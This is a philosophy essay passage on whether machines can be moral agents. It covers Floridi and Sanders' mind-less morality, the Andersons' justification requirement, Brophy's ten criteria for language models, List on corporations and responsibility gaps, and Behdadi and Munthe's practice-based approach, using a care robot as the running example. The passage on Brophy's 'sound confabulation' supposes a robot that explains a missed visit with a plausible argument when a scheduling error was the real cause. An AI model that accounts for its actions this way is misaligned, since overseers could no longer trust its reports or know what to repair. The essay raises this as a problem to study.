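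What they share is only the means-end requirement. A nurse who settles for a good enough schedule satisfies it without maximizing expected utility.

The conceptions can still conflict. When Kant's prince threatens to hang a man unless he testifies falsely, a Hobbesian would lie to stay alive and a Kantian would refuse. The man may be capable of both kinds of reasoning and torn between them, but he can't give priority to both. Human-like rationality could support either choice, because he may fear for himself and also pity the person he would be lying about.

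A machine could have one kind of rationality and be barred from another, for different reasons:

- **By definition.** The perfect planner can't be human-like, because human-like reasoning is reasoning with limited resources.
- **By design.** The planner isn't Hobbesian because of its goal, which engineers could change.
- **In principle.** If nothing that people make can have Kantian freedom, no machine can be Kantian, however well it plans or bargains. If feelings require a living body, no machine can be fully human-like.

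A machine might also be Kantian but not human-like, as a holy will without feelings would be. It would still need some instrumental rationality, because otherwise it would have no way to act on its principles.

### Mind-less morality

Some philosophers think a moral agent needs none of the three richer kinds. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend a "mind-less morality" in which an agent can do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. Their three conditions are about how a system changes. Suppose a system is in state s, receives input i, and moves to a new state according to a rule f:

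s′ = f(s, i)

- **Interactivity.** The system changes its state in response to input.
- **Independence.** It can also change its state without input. (Floridi and Sanders call this autonomy, but Behdadi and Munthe rename it because philosophers usually mean something stronger by that word.)
- **Adaptability.** It can change the rule f.

An ordinary thermostat meets only the first condition, but one that learns when people go to bed and revises its own heating schedule overnight arguably meets all three.

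Whether a system meets them depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features we choose to observe. Suppose a language-model agent keeps notes on its mistakes and consults them later. A user sees that the system now responds differently. An engineer may see the notes as more input to a model whose weights haven't changed, and whose rule f is therefore the same.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use this difference between the user's view and the designer's to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They imagine an agent controlled by a table that it cannot modify. The designer can see this even if the user can't, so they conclude that the agent is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

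Floridi and Sanders define morality as a threshold on what we observe. If v(a) measures the harm that action a does and T is the threshold, an agent is good if v(a) ≤ T for every action, and evil if any action exceeds T. This standard is very strict. Suppose the care robot gives 20 doses a night and each dose has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold. After 500 nights, the chance that the robot is still good is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The same would be true of a careful nurse with the same error rate, yet we wouldn't call her evil. We could apply the threshold to a month's work instead, but someone would have to decide how many mistakes a good agent may make.

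Floridi and Sanders argue that we can't observe anyone's mind directly. We decide who is a moral agent from what we can observe, so they think the observable features are all we need. Behdadi and Munthe answer with Johansson's (2010) argument that moral agency may require mental states, but that we should treat anything with the usual outward signs as if it had them. Doctors can diagnose measles from a rash without thinking that the rash is the disease. The difficulty of observing minds therefore affects how we identify moral agents, but it doesn't show that moral agents need no minds.

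### Agents and causes of harm

Conditions this weak seem to count some things that merely cause harm as moral agents. A hurricane fails them because it can't change the laws that govern it, but a colony of bacteria in Ruth's nursing home seems to meet them. It responds to antibiotics, mutates without outside prompting, and becomes resistant, which changes how it responds to the next dose. If it kills a patient, it exceeds any reasonable threshold, so it appears to be an evil moral agent.

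Floridi and Sanders might accept this. They already count animals and organisations as possible moral agents, and they admit that their view enlarges the class. But they don't blame such agents. Calling something a source of evil lets us correct or remove it instead of searching for a guilty human who may not exist. This is useful advice about adaptive systems, because once a system has rewritten its own rules, we may not be able to predict its behaviour from its original design.

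But the same advice applies to the bacteria, so it doesn't explain the difference between doing wrong and causing harm. Brey (2014) proposes treating technological artefacts as "moral factors", things that play a role in moral situations without being moral agents. That concept is all Floridi and Sanders need for correcting dangerous systems. Their conditions are unnecessary for moral conformity, which even a cash machine achieves, and too weak for acting for moral reasons or for answerability.

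### Right action with a justification

In a 2007 passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson say that a machine needs to do what we would consider morally correct and also be able to justify it by citing an acceptable principle "that it is following". They think free will and intentionality are necessary for responsibility, but not for meeting these two requirements.

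The bacteria now fail, because they can't justify anything. How much the condition requires of a machine depends on what "following" means. The Andersons' own program, MedEthEx, gave medical advice by applying principles such as avoiding harm and respecting the patient's choices. Brophy (2025) explains in *Black Box Deployed* that people can trace its recommendations through the steps that produced them. If its output lists respect for the patient's choices as the reason, that principle did affect the recommendation.

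A language model's stated principle may have had no effect on its answer. If the Andersons require only that a machine do the right thing and print a suitable principle, a cash machine could qualify by displaying "I pay what I owe" after each withdrawal. If the principle has to guide the action, the machine must be able to apply it to new cases and act differently when the principle no longer applies. This is a kind of practical rationality and much closer to acting for moral reasons, though it doesn't require feelings or Kantian freedom.

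Separating moral agency from responsibility also raises a problem. Behdadi and Munthe point out that if a moral agent does something wrong, we normally think the agent has done wrong and may deserve blame for it. On the Andersons' view, the machine's act can be wrong even though the wrong isn't attributable to the machine. To accept this view, someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve blame would need an argument against that belief, which a new definition of "moral agent" doesn't provide.

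### Criteria for language models

Brophy proposes ten criteria for language models that have to make morally important decisions:

- **Moral concordance:** its behaviour fits widely accepted moral principles.
- **Context sensitivity:** it notices the morally relevant details of a situation.
- **Normative integrity:** it holds to its values and resists biases in its training data.
- **Metaethical awareness:** it allows for reasonable moral disagreement.
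- **Systemic resilience:** it keeps working when someone tries to manipulate it.
- **Trustworthiness:** people have good grounds to rely on it.
- **Corrigibility:** it changes in response to correction.
- **Partial transparency:** it gives some useful insight into its decisions.
- **Functional autonomy:** it can act independently within moral limits.
- **Moral imagination:** it can suggest something better than the options it learned from.

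These are criteria for deciding whether to use a system. Brophy assumes that language models are not moral agents and describes them as *simulating* moral agency. The proposal therefore leaves open whether moral agency requires a richer kind of rationality, though it might let us decide whether to use a care robot without settling that question.

Several of the criteria also describe behaviour that other philosophers would call rationality. Context sensitivity is a large part of practical wisdom, and normative integrity resembles a Kantian's refusal to make exceptions. If these capacities are dispositions, as Behdadi and Munthe think many of them are, a system that reliably met all ten criteria would have much of that rationality. Brophy would still say that it lacked understanding and consciousness.

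Brophy holds that a model's justification should give reasons that people can assess and accept, but need not describe how the model reached its decision. He calls this "sound confabulation". It may be enough to defend a single decision, but it is less useful for predicting the next one. If the robot failed to return to Ruth because of a scheduling error, but gave an excellent argument about another patient's needs, the nursing home would not know what to repair.

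Brophy illustrates the criteria with a driverless bus and includes ChatGPT-4o's answers to hypothetical dilemmas about it. The answers show that a model could discuss such cases well in 2025, but driving the bus would test much more. Brophy accepts that many of the criteria are hard to measure in real settings.

### Corporations as artificial agents

List thinks we already hold one kind of artificial agent, the company, responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company that ran it, but no individual was legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls this shortfall a responsibility gap and argues that we can close it by holding the company responsible as well as its members. Autonomous AI systems could produce similar gaps if they cause harm even though everyone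 who made and ran them was careful.

Wanting to close a responsibility gap isn't enough to make something responsible. If it were, we could hold hurricanes responsible. List therefore requires that a responsible entity be able to make moral judgments about its choices and respond to them, have the information it needs to make those judgments, and have control over what it chooses. Companies can meet the first condition through ethics committees and procedures for acting on their decisions. We can give such a company a moral reason to change its plans and ask it to justify them.

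List regards companies as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics, and concludes that an electronic system could in principle meet the same conditions. Someone could object that a company responds to moral reasons only because its members do. List replies that what matters is whether the whole organisation responds, and that a machine could do so by a different mechanism. This makes responsible machines conceivable, but companies give us little evidence that anyone can build one without moral agents among its parts.

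List doesn't require consciousness, but he does require more than instrumental rationality. He says that an agent, such as an animal, can pursue goals without being fit to be held responsible. He also requires a capacity for moral judgment, which is weaker than Kantian rationality, since the company's reason for acting on a judgment need not be that it could will that judgment as a law for everyone.

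In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma (2009) holds that it is irrational to praise or punish anything that can't feel pride or shame. Companies are a problem for this view because they can't feel either, yet fines can change what they do. But fines work on a company because it aims to make money, and a care robot may not have that aim.

List's practical proposal allows for this. Regulators would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems were fit to be held responsible or legal representatives took on full responsibility for them. Where neither was realistic, owners or operators could be held strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had not been negligent. These rules would protect Ruth whether or not the robot is a moral agent.

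### Practices instead of conditions

Behdadi and Munthe recommend that we stop asking which conditions make something a moral agent. They think people in this debate often mean different things by the term, and that their disagreements don't help anyone decide what to do with actual machines. They say we should instead ask how far to include machines in practices that normally presuppose moral agency, such as making promises and holding each other responsible. One model is how we give children more responsibility as they grow up. Another, which they take from Sullins, is how we treat working dogs, whose role depends on their training.

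They also suggest that we err on the side of including machines, because it would be worse to exclude a real moral agent than to include something that isn't one. This may not be true of blame. If people hold a robot responsible by mistake, the company that made it may escape. Let q be the probability that the robot is a moral agent, E the cost of wrongly excluding it and I the cost of wrongly including it. Including it is the better choice if

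qE > (1 − q)I

If q is 5%, including the robot is justified only if wrongly excluding it would be more than 19 times as bad as wrongly including it. The answer may also differ between practices, because letting a robot explain itself does much less harm than letting it take the blame in place of its maker.

Behdadi and Munthe recognise that their approach leads to a "demarcation problem". Any criterion for including someone or something in a practice may exclude some people who belong in it or let in some machines that don't. If we tried to avoid criteria about capacities by including whatever it is useful to include, we would, as they point out, have to ask whether to blame infants, or people with severe intellectual disabilities, whenever blaming them was useful. The natural objection is that these people can't understand the blame or respond to it, which is a claim about their capacities.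 Capacities also affect what is useful, since blaming a thermostat achieves nothing.

Suppose the nursing home has to decide whether patients may rely on the care robot's promises. It would want to know whether the robot can find a way to keep a promise when it is running late, which depends on its instrumental rationality, and whether it keeps its word when nobody will find out, which is where Hobbesian and Kantian agents differ. So even under the proposal, the nursing home has to ask what kind of rationality the robot has. Behdadi and Munthe allow for this, saying that all the features from the old debate can still count as reasons for or against including a machine.

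The proposal does free us from having to give one answer for every purpose. The home could let Ruth rely on the robot's promises because the robot has a good record of keeping them, and still hold the manufacturer liable when the robot breaks one.
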